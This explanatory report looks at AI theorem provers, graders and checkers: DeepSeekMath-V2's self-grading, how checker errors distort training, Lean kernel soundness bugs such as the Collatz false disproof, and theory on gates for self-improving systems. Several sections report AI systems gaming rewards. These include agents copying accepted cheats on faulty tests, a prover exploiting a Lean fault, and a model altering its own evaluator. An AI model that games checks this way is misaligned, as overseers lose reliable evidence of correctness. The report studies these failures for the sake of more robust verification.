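The quality of the self-review depends on how close the generator's own score is to the grader's and on how the second grader rates the critique. The table shows the highest reward the generator can earn in each case.

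| Grader's score | Generator's own score | Highest reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

Admitting a fault pays better than hiding it, and fixing the fault pays better still.

As the generator improves, its mistakes become harder to spot, so the grader needs new examples. At first, mathematicians labeled them with help from the grader's critiques. Later, the system labeled new proofs automatically. It writes many independent critiques of each proof. When a critique reports a fault, the second grader checks it several times, and most of those checks must confirm the fault. If enough confirmed critiques give the lowest score, that score becomes the label. If the checks confirm no faults, the label is 1. The system discards unclear cases or sends them to mathematicians.

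In each round, the team trained the grader first and then started the generator from the grader's weights. The next round's grader started from a model that combined grading and generating skills. In the last two rounds, automatic labels entirely replaced human ones, and Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgments.

### Whether the grader and generator improve together

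On 31 problems proposed for the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, the grader gave proofs higher scores when the generator could review and revise its work up to seven times. Because the scores came from the grader itself, the result mainly shows that the generator learned to write proofs that the grader scores highly.

Expert marking is stronger evidence. For the hardest contests, the system started with 64 proofs of each problem, wrote 64 critiques of each proof, and revised the best proofs for up to 16 rounds. Mathematicians then marked the top-scoring proof for each problem. The system fully solved five of six problems from the 2025 Olympiad, four of six from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, and 11 of 12 from the 2024 Putnam competition. It scored 118 out of 120 on the Putnam, where the best human score was 90.

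The proofs for the fully solved problems also passed all 64 of the system's own checks. For the other problems, the system usually identified the real faults in its proofs. Its verdicts agreed well with the experts' on these 24 problems, but the problems are a small sample of one kind of mathematics.

These results show that the finished model was good at both proving and grading, but not how much each skill helped the other. To find out, researchers could freeze the grader after the first round, train the generator for just as long, and have experts mark the proofs from both versions.

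Several things help keep the two graders accurate. Both started with human labels, and experts checked the later automatic labels. Confirming a fault that someone has pointed out is also easier than finding one, so the second grader has the easier job.

The labeling rule can still pass a faulty proof if every critique misses the fault, because the second grader examines only critiques that report one, to reject any that are invented. If each critique had a 10% chance of finding a certain mistake, all 64 would miss it only about once in 850 proofs. If the chance were 0.1%, they would all miss it 94% of the time, and the faulty proof would enter the training data labeled as correct. The next grader would then learn to accept similar mistakes.

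The generator also affects which mistakes the grader has to catch. In a study cited by Gupta and Joshi, a different grader rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak generator but only 17% from a strong one. Because DeepSeekMath-V2's generator and grader share weights, they may also share blind spots. Yi and colleagues proved that a generator can converge on what a fixed checker mistakenly treats as true. In DeepSeekMath-V2, the grader also changes during training, partly toward labels that its earlier versions produced.

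### What checker errors do to training

Random checker errors are easier to analyze than errors the generator can learn to trigger. Suppose the checker accepts right answers at rate t and wrong ones at rate f, as in the earlier formula for the store's accuracy. A right answer earns an average reward of t and a wrong one earns f. Training depends on the difference:

J = t − f

If J is positive, the model still learns, but more slowly. If J is zero, it learns nothing, and if J is negative, it learns to give wrong answers.

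On one mathematics benchmark, a simple rule for comparing answers rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, so J was about 0.90. A language-model judge rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, so J was about 0.50. If all these errors were random, the judge would still be usable, but learning would be a little over half as fast as with the rule.

Experiments partly support the theory. In one study in Gupta and Joshi's review, a Qwen model reached 72.0% accuracy even when researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of questions (J = 0.2), compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. A Llama model collapsed when they reversed only 30% (J = 0.4), so the formula leaves out something about the model or the training method. In another study, false acceptances did more damage than false rejections at the same J. Models trained to write programs scored 14.6 when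 most errors were false acceptances and 16.0 when most were false rejections, compared with 20.8 without errors.

Checker errors that a model can learn to exploit can be much worse. In a controlled arithmetic experiment, a checker accepted any answer with a certain feature that the model could easily produce, even if the answer was wrong. Accuracy fell to 0.6%, versus 85.6% with a correct checker. With a different feature, accuracy stalled at 64.3%. When another feature worked only half the time, the model didn't learn to use it. The damage depended on how often the model already produced the feature and how much reward it gained by doing so.

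The same thing happens with checkers that nobody has deliberately broken. When one model was trained against a language-model judge, five of ten runs collapsed after the model found answers that the judge wrongly accepted. In another study, incomplete software tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 points but hardly changed accuracy on new problems. In the most extreme case, a model that could alter its own evaluator did so in 99.9% of attempts, and its true success rate fell to 1.2%.

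### Correcting training with audits

Rising reward can therefore hide falling accuracy. Suppose every answer the checker rejects is wrong. If it accepts 50% of a model's answers and a fifth of those are wrong, 40% of all answers are right. After more training, the checker accepts 60% of the model's answers, but two-fifths of those are wrong. The reward has risen, while the share of right answers has fallen to 36%.

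Moya, Thornley and Lin showed that such errors can't be detected from the training record. They also proved that no automatic correction based only on that record can guarantee fewer accepted errors without risking fewer right answers. Suppose two answers, A and B, are accepted but only one is right. The record looks the same in either case, so a correction that makes B rarer helps if A is right and does harm if B is right. An audit that establishes whether one of them is correct is enough to determine which answer is right.

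Moya and colleagues use such audits to adjust training. An auditor checks whether each answer in a sample of accepted answers is correct, and the method uses those labels to train the model away from wrong answers that were accepted and toward correct ones. In their language-model experiment, reward rose under ordinary training while accuracy fell. The correction reversed the fall in accuracy, even though only some of the answers were audited.

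The mathematical guarantee applies only to the current model, and only if the correction is strong enough to outweigh the effect of the faulty reward. Audits therefore have to continue as the model changes. They also need a more reliable check than the original checker provides, and such a check may be expensive on the hard problems where errors are most common.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

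Bad examples can spread without training if agents can read each other's accepted work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents. In one group of experiments, agents received programming problems with a faulty test. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test, or report the fault. The instructions forbade writing code to satisfy the faulty test, and Vaid counted doing so as cheating.

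When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of accepted and rejected work, 33% cheated in the first round, although the record was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests is accepted. When single agents received that sentence and an empty record, 30 of 68 (44%) cheated.

Seeing a teammate's cheat accepted had a stronger effect. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing this. Showing them that the cheat had been rejected did little to prevent cheating. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

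The shared record works like OProver's memory of earlier proofs, except that Lean does not check each new result. The faulty test also accepts copied cheats, so each copy becomes another example for the next agent. Deleting the cheats from the record may not stop the cheating, because agents that had learned to cheat also cheated on new tasks.

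## Recorded faults in proof checkers and in the statements they check

In 2026, people found several ways to make Lean accept false theorems, some through mistakes in its kernel and others through mistakes in the software around it. These faults matter here because a stronger checker, such as Lean's kernel, is the natural remedy for a test that agents can cheat. A checker can also correctly approve a theorem that isn't the one people wanted. Case reports show that such failures happen and how, but not how common they are, because nobody can count the undiscovered faults.

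### A false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add one when it is odd. Starting from 6, for example, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1.

On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the conjecture, produced with AI assistance. It contained no `sorry`, and Lean's kernel accepted it. So did nanoda, a second kernel that Chris Bailey had written independently in another programming language. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it. Lean's developers had a fix ready within an hour (de Moura, 2026, *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*).

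When the kernel processed certain complicated definitions of new data types, it dropped one part without checking it, so that part could contain a meaningless expression. The component of Lean that reads ordinary source code would have rejected the expression, so the disproof used metaprogramming, in which a Lean file contains a program that builds definitions and gives them directly to the kernel.

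Nanoda examined the expression that Lean's kernel skipped, but an older version wrongly accepted it because of an unrelated fault in a different check. The disproof therefore passed both Lean's kernel and that version of nanoda. Jeremy Chen had already reported nanoda's fault, and a corrected version came out a week before Gopinathan's report.

Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda. He seems to have known that the disproof was false. In *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, one of the two authors writes that Kumar used the fault playfully to publicize his company, which relies on a different proof checker. The case therefore isn't an example of a prover deceiving its user, but it does show that an AI-assisted proof can get past two kernels.

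### The value of a second checker

Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, discusses the case in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026). He knows of no instance in which an independent checker caught an error that had passed a proof assistant's kernel. He also argues that storing complete proofs for such checkers uses a lot of memory and pushes designers to put more into the kernel. He prefers an older design in which the programming language ensures that only the basic rules of inference can create a theorem, so the system doesn't need to store proofs. He acknowledges that Isabelle has had soundness faults too.

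De Moura draws the opposite conclusion, since fooling both checkers took two separate faults and an up-to-date nanoda would have rejected the disproof. Soon afterward, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used an AI specialized in cybersecurity to find more faults in Lean's kernel, and nanoda caught all of them. This partly answers Paulson by showing that a second kernel can reject what the first one accepts, but people found these faults by looking for them, not because nanoda rejected a theorem they already believed.

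A second kernel helps most when it doesn't share code or design with the first. Lean4lean, a third checker, had the same fault as the official kernel because its treatment of these definitions was copied from that kernel. Requiring the two to agree would not have protected against this fault.

A kernel fault like this one is especially harmful in a feedback loop because the same trick works on every statement, however hard. False proofs would therefore make up the largest share of accepted results on the hardest problems, where valid proofs are rare.

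The security advisory *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026) warned that systems relying on Lean-verified results from untrusted sources "may inherit unsound results." It recommended rechecking existing proofs with the repaired kernel where security depends on them. If a proof failed the recheck, a loop would also have to find everything that relied on it. This matters for libraries such as Tau Ceti, a Lean library written by AI. According to the Lean FRO, the nonprofit that develops Lean, mathematicians choose Tau Ceti's targets, AI agents write the proofs, and AI reviewers judge every addition. The library already has over three million lines, and later work builds on it.

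### Other kernel faults

Three days before Kumar published the disproof, Lean's developers had repaired another kernel fault, which Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), a malicious program could exploit it only by running in the same process as the kernel, where it already had simpler ways to get a bad proof accepted. Comparator, the tool that matches a submitted proof to a trusted statement in Lean's recommended check, was not vulnerable to this fault. The Collatz fault was more serious because it could get past comparator as well, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026).

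By August 10, the summer's search had led to a dozen changes to the kernel and the code around it. The table sorts these changes using the descriptions in the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), and includes the fixes for Hulin's fault and the Collatz fault.

| Reason for the change | Number of changes |
|---|---|
| Soundness fault that could get past comparator | 2 |
| Soundness fault that could not get past comparator | 3 |
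| Possible soundness fault | 1 |
| Mistake not known to affect soundness | 2 |
| Extra checks as a precaution | 4 |

The two faults in the first row could get past comparator only if it ran without an additional kernel such as nanoda, or with one that had a fault of its own. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026), de Moura mentions a second postmortem, which he published on August 24, on a "kernel soundness bug hunt." By October, Lean included kernels that came with proofs of their own consistency. A search with Claude Opus 4.6 also found seven faults in the kernel of Rocq, another widely used proof assistant.

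These numbers don't show how many faults remain. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean's checkers, recalls very few soundness faults in earlier years and then a short spike in 2026. He attributes the spike to AI models that had become very good at finding bugs (Breitner 2026, *Riemann con leche*). The faults may have gone unnoticed for years because no one looked hard enough. De Moura expects more, and Brossard quotes his comment, "This is going to keep happening."

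The numbers also do not show how many existing theorems are wrong. The Collatz fault and those that Selsam found could be reached only through metaprogramming, so an ordinary proof is unlikely to use one by accident. A loop in which the generator writes only standard proof steps is therefore less exposed than one in which an agent can write any Lean program. De Moura nevertheless rejects restricting metaprogramming as a way to protect the kernel. An attacker could still write Lean's compiled files directly or change the computer's memory, so the kernel has to reject bad definitions on its own.

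### Faults in the software around the kernel

A kernel also depends on a compiler, which turns its source code into a running program, and on a runtime, which handles tasks such as memory and arithmetic with very large numbers. If either is faulty, the kernel can give a wrong answer even when its source code is correct. Proofs that use `native_decide` rely on this software more directly, because they take the result of compiled code as an assumption.

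The security company Trail of Bits found a fault in Lean while experimenting with code review using GPT-5.6. For certain extreme inputs, a function that extracts part of a text returned one result under its logical definition and another when compiled. Calculating the same extract both ways made it possible to prove in Lean that an empty text was equal to a non-empty one. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* uses that contradiction to prove the theorem in a few lines, whereas the genuine formalization took 13 million. The editor marked the short proof as checked.

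The kernel had worked correctly in accepting a valid argument from a false assumption, and the assumption appeared in the list that Lean prints on request. ProofEvolve's final recheck would have excluded such a proof, but a loop that checked only for the editor's mark of approval would have stored it. The faulty function was in every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1. Lean's developers merged a first repair about three hours after the report. Another, five days after the report, removed the remaining mismatch.

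kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes another case, in which the fault was outside the proof. The author fed large numbers of unusual inputs to a verified version of zlib, a common data compression program, and found a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime. This memory error can crash a program or let an attacker take control of it. A theorem about a program normally describes its source code and assumes that the runtime works correctly. If a loop stored verified programs for reuse, those programs could fail even if all the theorems about them were true.

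Rerunning a check on the same software would repeat the same mistake. A kernel written in another language avoids this because it has a different compiler and runtime. One of Lean's new kernels is therefore a Rust translation of another, and de Moura considers it very unlikely that both versions share a runtime fault.

### Whether provers exploit these faults unprompted

People found most of the faults described so far by looking for them. For a feedback loop, it matters more whether a prover will find and exploit faults without being asked. As of December 2026, Breitner had not seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless explicitly asked to, although he had seen publicity stunts that made it look as if one had.

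A generator can learn to exploit a fault without setting out to cheat, because training can reinforce a faulty proof that it finds by chance. The paper on DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a later model in the family that STP started from, reports that a trained prover exploited a fault in the Lean software that checked its proofs. One report can't show how often this happens.

Private training runs may contain other cases. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* is signed by Max and Thomas, who disagree about how worried to be. Max points out that it is unclear whether OpenAI found all the kernel faults it reported by deliberate search or came across some of them when models cheated during training. De Moura's account of a specialized cybersecurity AI suggests deliberate search, at least for the faults he describes.

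The two have bet $256 on whether, within a year, a flawed AI-generated proof will pass comparator and then survive at least 48 hours of attention from experienced Lean programmers. The flaw could be a bug in Lean or a subtly wrong statement. Max bets that it will happen, because reinforcement learning regularly produces models that cheat and their abilities are growing quickly. Thomas, who reviews metaprograms for mathlib, also expects more faults and more cheating, but doubts that they would stay hidden that long. Programmers can export a suspicious proof as plain data and examine it in many ways without running its code. Writing out the bad definition in the Collatz disproof as ordinary source code, for example, immediately produces an error.

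Thomas's argument is more reassuring for famous conjectures than for training loops. Experts will examine a disproof of the Collatz conjecture, but nobody reads every one of the millions of proofs in a store like OProver's. If the cheating occurs in proofs of routine exercises, a fault that an expert could find in an afternoon may go unnoticed indefinitely.

### Statements that differ from the claim

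Checking a proof with more kernels does not catch an error in the formal statement. In the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard proposed four tests for AI-written Lean code. The first is whether the formal statement matches the theorem as people understand it. The others are whether the code compiles, uses only the accepted axioms, and passes a check by a second kernel.

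One of Buzzard's examples is a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for any natural numbers a, b and c. In Lean the natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. This mistake would do little harm in a loop, because no valid proof exists and the attempts would only waste computing time. Mistakes that make a statement easier to prove than the intended one are dangerous, because the loop then records a success.

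Modern theorems can be much harder to read than this one. A proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, depends on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond mathlib. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The meaning of the formal theorem depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the most exceptional groups.

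Buzzard considers the proof itself the best evidence that the statement is right. This makes sense for some mistakes. If a wrong definition left a genuine group off the list, the theorem would be false and a sound kernel would not accept a proof of it. But if a loose definition covered too many groups, the theorem would become easier to prove. A successful proof is therefore weaker evidence against this second kind of mistake, which matters most in a loop.

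In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 AI-generated mathematics papers, many with Lean code. For about 38 of the 290 theorems that came with code, or 13%, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main result, and Buzzard suspects that some formalizations were unfinished at release. Still, a loop that counted a paper's theorem as proved whenever the Lean code passed would have recorded about 38 unsupported successes.

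The website Artificial Wasteland applied Buzzard's questions to the 26 Lean files behind its own pages. Its *The Footprint Moved* reports that six kernels accepted all 26 files, but 13 statements on the pages were stronger than what the files proved. The site corrected those statements. The audit is small and covers one site, and OpenAI's papers are one company's output, so neither gives a general error rate. But both give a count of mismatches in a known number of files, which the reports of kernel faults can't provide.

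### The dispute over the Navier–Stokes proof

A proof with the right formal statement can also provide less support than readers assume. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can "blow up," meaning they can give infinite speeds. The proof allows an outside force to act on the fluid. According to OpenAI's account, which Willison quotes, AI agents found an argument, and GPT-6 Astra then spent another 17 hours formalizing and verifying it in Lean. Scientific American reported that the Lean certification "all but guarantees its correctness," and Hales includes the result in a list of formalized theorems.

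Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, accept that the theorem is correct but object to the written proof published with it. When someone asks an AI to translate a written proof into Lean, the translation usually counts as successful if Lean accepts it. The AI can meet that standard by finding a different proof, which provides no evidence that the written one works.

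They demonstrate this with the claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave ChatGPT a proof that wrongly factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). When they asked it to write the argument in Lean, ChatGPT used the correct factors and produced a valid proof, even though the original argument was wrong.

The written and Lean versions of OpenAI's proof differ in subtler ways. One lemma in the paper bounds the solution of an auxiliary equation and its derivatives. To bound the first m derivatives of the solution, the written lemma needs bounds on m + 4 derivatives of the input. The closest Lean version is weaker because it needs bounds on m + 5. Both proofs add up contributions from infinitely many frequencies, but the Lean proof makes them shrink faster than necessary, which requires a smoother input. Elsewhere, the two proofs use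 substantially different arguments and reach different bounds on the effect of pressure.

Bastounis and colleagues conclude that the written proof needs the same peer review as any other paper, because the Lean code can't confirm that it is correct. They don't claim that the proof is wrong. But OpenAI described the code as formalizing "the results presented in" its papers, which doesn't imply that every intermediate step is the same. The Lean proof is enough to establish whether blowup occurs, provided that its final statement is right, but not to support a mathematician's use of the paper's stronger lemma elsewhere.

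Bastounis and colleagues also prove that translating mathematical text faithfully is, in general, harder than deciding whether a given program will ever stop (the halting problem), which no program can do in every case. No automatic translator can therefore be perfect for all mathematical writing, but people can still compare one lemma with its translation, as Bastounis and colleagues did.

People also disagree about whether OpenAI proved the theorem that mathematicians most wanted. According to Howlett's *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, the proof seems eligible for the million-dollar prize for the Navier–Stokes problem, but only through a controversial loophole. A proof checker can't settle this, because the dispute is about which question people meant to ask.

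The effect of these differences on a loop would depend on what the loop stores. If it keeps only the Lean lemmas, later proofs can safely rely on the version with m + 5 derivatives. If it also trains on the written paper and labels all of it as verified, the stronger version with m + 4 enters the training data even though Lean never checked it. Rechecking the Lean code would not reveal the problem, since that code is correct.

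## What theory says about a system approving changes to its own checker

Lean's developers themselves judged whether each repair made to its kernel in 2026 was correct. A system that improved its own checker would have to make these decisions automatically. Its gate, the procedure that decides whether a new version replaces the current one, would need evidence that the new checker is no worse than the old one. A proof would be the strongest evidence, but theorems in logic limit what a system can prove about its own rules, and theorems about computation limit what any automatic gate can decide.

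### Gödel's and Löb's theorems

Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, from 1931, applies to formal systems that include basic arithmetic and whose axioms a computer could list. If such a system is consistent, meaning that no contradiction follows from its axioms, it can't prove its own consistency.

Löb's theorem, from 1955, is more general. Let T be such a system and φ any statement. If T proves "if T proves φ, then φ is true," then T also proves φ. As *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) explains, a proof system that can't prove a statement therefore can't prove that its own proof of that statement would be correct.

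The proof uses a sentence L that refers to itself: "If T proves L, then φ is true." Gödel's methods make it possible to write such sentences in arithmetic. Suppose T proves L. Then T also proves that it proves L, and combining this with L gives a proof of φ. By the theorem's assumption, φ is then true. So if T proves L, φ is true, which is what L states. This argument can be carried out within T, so T proves L and therefore proves φ.

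Gödel's theorem is the case where φ is "0 = 1." If T proved its own consistency, it would prove that it never proves 0 = 1, and so it would trivially prove "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1." By Löb's theorem, T would then prove 0 = 1, so it would be inconsistent.

Suppose a checker accepts proofs in T, and its gate allows a replacement only if T proves that everything the new checker accepts is true. Someone proposes a faster program that applies the same rules. For the gate to allow it, T would have to prove that every statement provable in T is true, including 0 = 1 if T proves it. A consistent T cannot prove this, so the gate has to reject even an exact copy of the current checker.

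The gate can avoid this problem by requiring only a proof that the old checker would also accept every statement the new one accepts, as Milawa did for its higher-level checkers. An exact copy of the old checker meets this requirement easily. However, the proof justifies only as much trust in the new checker as people already had in the old one. Proving that the rules themselves are consistent requires assuming more than those rules can prove, and this also applies to proofs about Lean's kernels.

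### The tiling problem

In a 2013 draft on "tiling agents," Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied the same difficulty in agents that build their own successors. LessWrong's *tiling agents* defines tiling as a repeating pattern in which each agent creates a similar or slightly better version of itself.

Suppose an agent acts only after proving that an action is safe, and its successor will follow the same rule with the same axioms. Before building the successor, the agent has to prove that the successor's actions will be safe. It can't check them one by one, because a better successor will find actions that the agent didn't foresee. It can prove that the successor will act only on proofs of safety. But to conclude that the actions will be safe, it needs the step from "there is a proof" to "it is true," which Löb's theorem blocks. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this the Löbian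 obstacle.

One way for a system to approve changes to its own checker is to give each successor weaker axioms. For example, the first system could use ordinary arithmetic plus ten layers, where each layer adds the axiom that everything provable in the system below it is true. A system with ten layers can approve a successor with nine, which can approve one with eight. After ten replacements no layers are left, so the method works only for a number of changes fixed at the start.

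Accepting more kinds of proof doesn't help. Suppose a machine may act on a proof of A, or on a proof that A is provable. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) points out that the machine might instead prove "either A is true or A is provable." Either would justify the action, but the machine has proved neither separately, so its rule doesn't let it act. The paper's remedy is to add to arithmetic a notion, weaker than truth, of what a reasoner may assert. The extended system can then verify its own soundness in this weaker sense.

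Other proposals weaken the logic or accept less than certainty. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once an agent can form sentences about its own beliefs, and presents two that avoid this. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes approximate trust in a successor over a limited period. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* discusses reasoners that estimate instead of proving. ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory, can prove that any finite selection of its own axioms is consistent, and any single proof uses only finitely many axioms. A reasoner could treat this as strong evidence that all of ZFC is consistent, and change its estimate if it found a contradiction. The paper describes it as plausible that such a reasoner could trust itself, because Löb's theorem doesn't seem to apply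 to estimates.

The loops in the earlier experiments don't run into the Löbian obstacle. OProver never changes its kernel, and DeepSeekMath-V2 changes its grader without requiring a proof that the new one is better.

### Schmidhuber's Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program, the Gödel machine, that must prove a change to itself will help before making it. The program has two parts. One works on the task and can be any ordinary learning algorithm. The other searches for proofs about the whole program, including the proof searcher itself. The proofs start from axioms that describe the hardware, the program's initial code, whatever is known about the environment, and a utility function, which measures expected future reward minus penalties for things such as computing time.

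The proof searcher looks for a new program and a proof that switching to it now has higher expected utility than continuing with the current one. Once it finds both, the machine switches. The new program may replace all of the old software, including the proof searcher.

Keeping the current program also means continuing to search, so the utility of keeping it includes that of any better replacement the search might find later. The proof therefore has to show that switching now is better than waiting. Schmidhuber concludes from this that, if the axioms are consistent, every switch is globally optimal relative to the axioms and the machine's resources. A benchmark score doesn't provide that assurance. Wang, Piękos and colleagues, in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, found a mismatch between coding agents' benchmark scores and their potential for further self-improvement.

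Requiring a proof means the machine can miss useful changes. Some may have no proof, by Gödel's theorem, and a real machine also misses any whose proofs it can't find in time. Some proofs could be easy. To justify doubling the speed of a subroutine, the machine only needs to show that the time saved outweighs the time spent switching, not calculate its exact future reward. Proofs about changes to a large trained network are much harder. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, say the practical difficulty is getting both a good enough model of a complex learning system and a proof about it.

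The search is also extremely slow at first. It runs all proof-writing programs and gives each a share of the time that halves with every extra bit of length. If the shortest program that produces the needed proof is 100 bits long, the search takes roughly 2<sup>100</sup>, or 10<sup>30</sup>, times as long as running that program alone. Schmidhuber proves that the search has the best possible order of complexity, but such results ignore constant factors like this one. The machine could later replace its searcher with a faster one, but it has to use the slow one to find the first proof.

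Even a valid proof shows that a change is an improvement only in the world the axioms describe. If the axioms omit a way the environment can penalize the machine, a provably useful change can still do harm. The Löbian obstacle also arises here, because a successor that will also act on proofs is hard to evaluate without assuming that those proofs are right. Schmidhuber's theorem guarantees that any switch the machine makes is good, but it doesn't guarantee that the machine will ever switch.

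### A candidate that defeats any gate

A gate can use proofs, tests, a trained model, or a combination of methods. The impossibility theorem in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, by Brian Moser and colleagues, covers all of these. If candidates can be any program, no automatic gate that always reaches a decision is both sound (accepting only improvements) and complete (accepting every improvement).

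Their example uses the simplest possible score. A program scores 1 if it outputs 1 when given the input 0, and it scores 0 if it outputs anything else or runs forever. The current program outputs 0, so its score is 0. The candidate does the following:

1. It runs the gate on the pair consisting of the current program and the candidate itself.
2. If the gate accepts, the candidate outputs 0.
3. If the gate rejects, the candidate outputs 1.

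If the gate accepts the candidate, the candidate scores 0 and is no improvement, so the gate isn't sound. If the gate rejects it, the candidate scores 1, so the gate has missed an improvement and isn't complete. For the first step, the candidate needs a copy of its own code, and Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that such a program exists. The gate must also always finish, since otherwise the candidate might wait forever.

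The same construction works for any score that depends only on what programs do, as long as some programs score higher than others. Moser and colleagues acknowledge that the result is close to Rice's 1953 theorem that no procedure can decide any nontrivial question about the behavior of all programs. Their proof adds an explicit candidate that uses the gate's decision to make that decision wrong, much as a model can learn to exploit a grader.

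Moser and colleagues also show that no search procedure can always succeed at an apparently easier task. The procedure only has to return one improvement whenever a given source of proposals contains one, rather than judge every candidate, and it may read the source's code. They build a source whose first proposal outputs 0 if the procedure selects it and 1 otherwise. All the other proposals are copies of the current program. If the procedure selects the first proposal, it has chosen a program that isn't an improvement, and if it doesn't, it has missed the only improvement.

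Adding randomness doesn't help either. If a gate uses coin flips and is wrong at most a third of the time on every input, another program can try every possible sequence of coin flips and take the more likely verdict. That program would be a perfect gate, which can't exist. Keeping the gate's code secret may stop a particular generator from building the troublesome candidate, but the candidate still exists, and a generator given enough verdicts can learn to predict the gate. The theorems don't cover gates that consult a person, because a person isn't a fixed program.

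### Fixed limits and drift

The guarantees return if the gate considers a fixed number of proposals, runs each for at most a fixed number of steps, and counts a program as failing if it hasn't finished by then. The gate can then try every proposal. It accepts only improvements in this time-limited score, and it finds one whenever the proposals include one. The earlier candidate no longer works because it has to run the whole gate before answering. That takes longer than the time limit, so the candidate times out and scores 0.

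This guarantee covers only the time-limited score, which can rise while the score people care about falls. Moser and colleagues show this with a series of ordinary programs that don't refer to themselves and aren't designed to fool the gate. In the version with six tasks, the first program solves all six but takes longer than the limit on each. Each update makes the program solve one more task within the limit and fail on another that it used to solve slowly.

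| Program | Solved within the limit | Solved too slowly | Not solved | Measured score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| After update 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| After update 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| After update 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The gate correctly accepts every update, because the measured score rises each time. Meanwhile the program loses half of its real ability.

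A sound checker doesn't prevent this drift, since all the counted successes are genuine. A prover could drift in the same way if its developers kept whichever version proved the most theorems with a ten-minute limit per theorem. Every proof Lean accepted would be valid, but the prover might gradually lose its ability to prove theorems whose proofs take an hour to find.

Moser and colleagues recommend keeping the short limit for routine decisions and occasionally re-evaluating with a longer one. If the longer limit covers the slow solutions, the four programs score 6, 5, 4 and 3, which makes the loss obvious. The comparison has to include an old version as well as the latest one, because the final program scores 3 under both limits and testing it alone would not reveal the loss. Even the longer limit cannot detect the loss of solutions that take longer still. Moser and colleagues leave open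 how fast drift can grow if the generator adapts to the schedule of re-evaluations.

### Statistical gates and proof-based gates

Computability theory rules out perfect gates, but a gate that made very few mistakes might be good enough. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, by Arsenios Scrivens, examines whether such a gate could oversee endless changes to a system's parameters. It sets two conditions:

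- **Bounded risk.** The false acceptance rates for unsafe changes, added up over all steps, must have a finite total.
- **Unending progress.** The acceptance rates for safe changes, added up in the same way, must have an infinite total.

Any constant error rate, however small, violates bounded risk. A gate that accepts 1% of unsafe changes has less than a 1% chance of stopping 500 of them in a row. If the rate instead falls from 1% to a quarter of 1%, then a ninth of 1%, and so on, the rates never add up to more than 1.7%. The gate therefore has to keep getting stricter, but not so strict that progress stops.

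Scrivens shows that this is usually impossible for classifiers, which judge a change by measured features, when safe and unsafe changes overlap in those features. In one example, the two kinds follow bell curves whose averages are one standard deviation apart. The best possible classifier accepts 9% of safe changes if it accepts 1% of unsafe ones, and about one safe change in 11,000 if it accepts one unsafe change in a million. If its acceptance rates for unsafe changes add up to one over a million steps, its acceptance rates for safe changes add up to at most 87. The same total is 500,000 for a proof-based gate that accepts half of the safe changes and never accepts an unsafe one.

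The impossibility result covers error rates that fall at least as fast as 1/n<sup>p</sup> for some p greater than 1. If the rates fall more slowly but still add up to a finite total, a classifier may be able to meet both conditions, but it still makes very slow progress over any realistic number of steps.

The proof-based gate in the example starts from a simulated robot controller that people have already verified. Suppose the robot stays at least a distance m from every obstacle on a set of test routes, and changing the controller's parameters by one unit shifts its path by at most L. Any controller whose parameters are within m/L of the original's is then safe on those routes. In one experiment m was 0.326 and L was 44.57, so the gate accepted any controller within 0.0073 of the original. Measuring a new controller's distance from the original takes almost no time.

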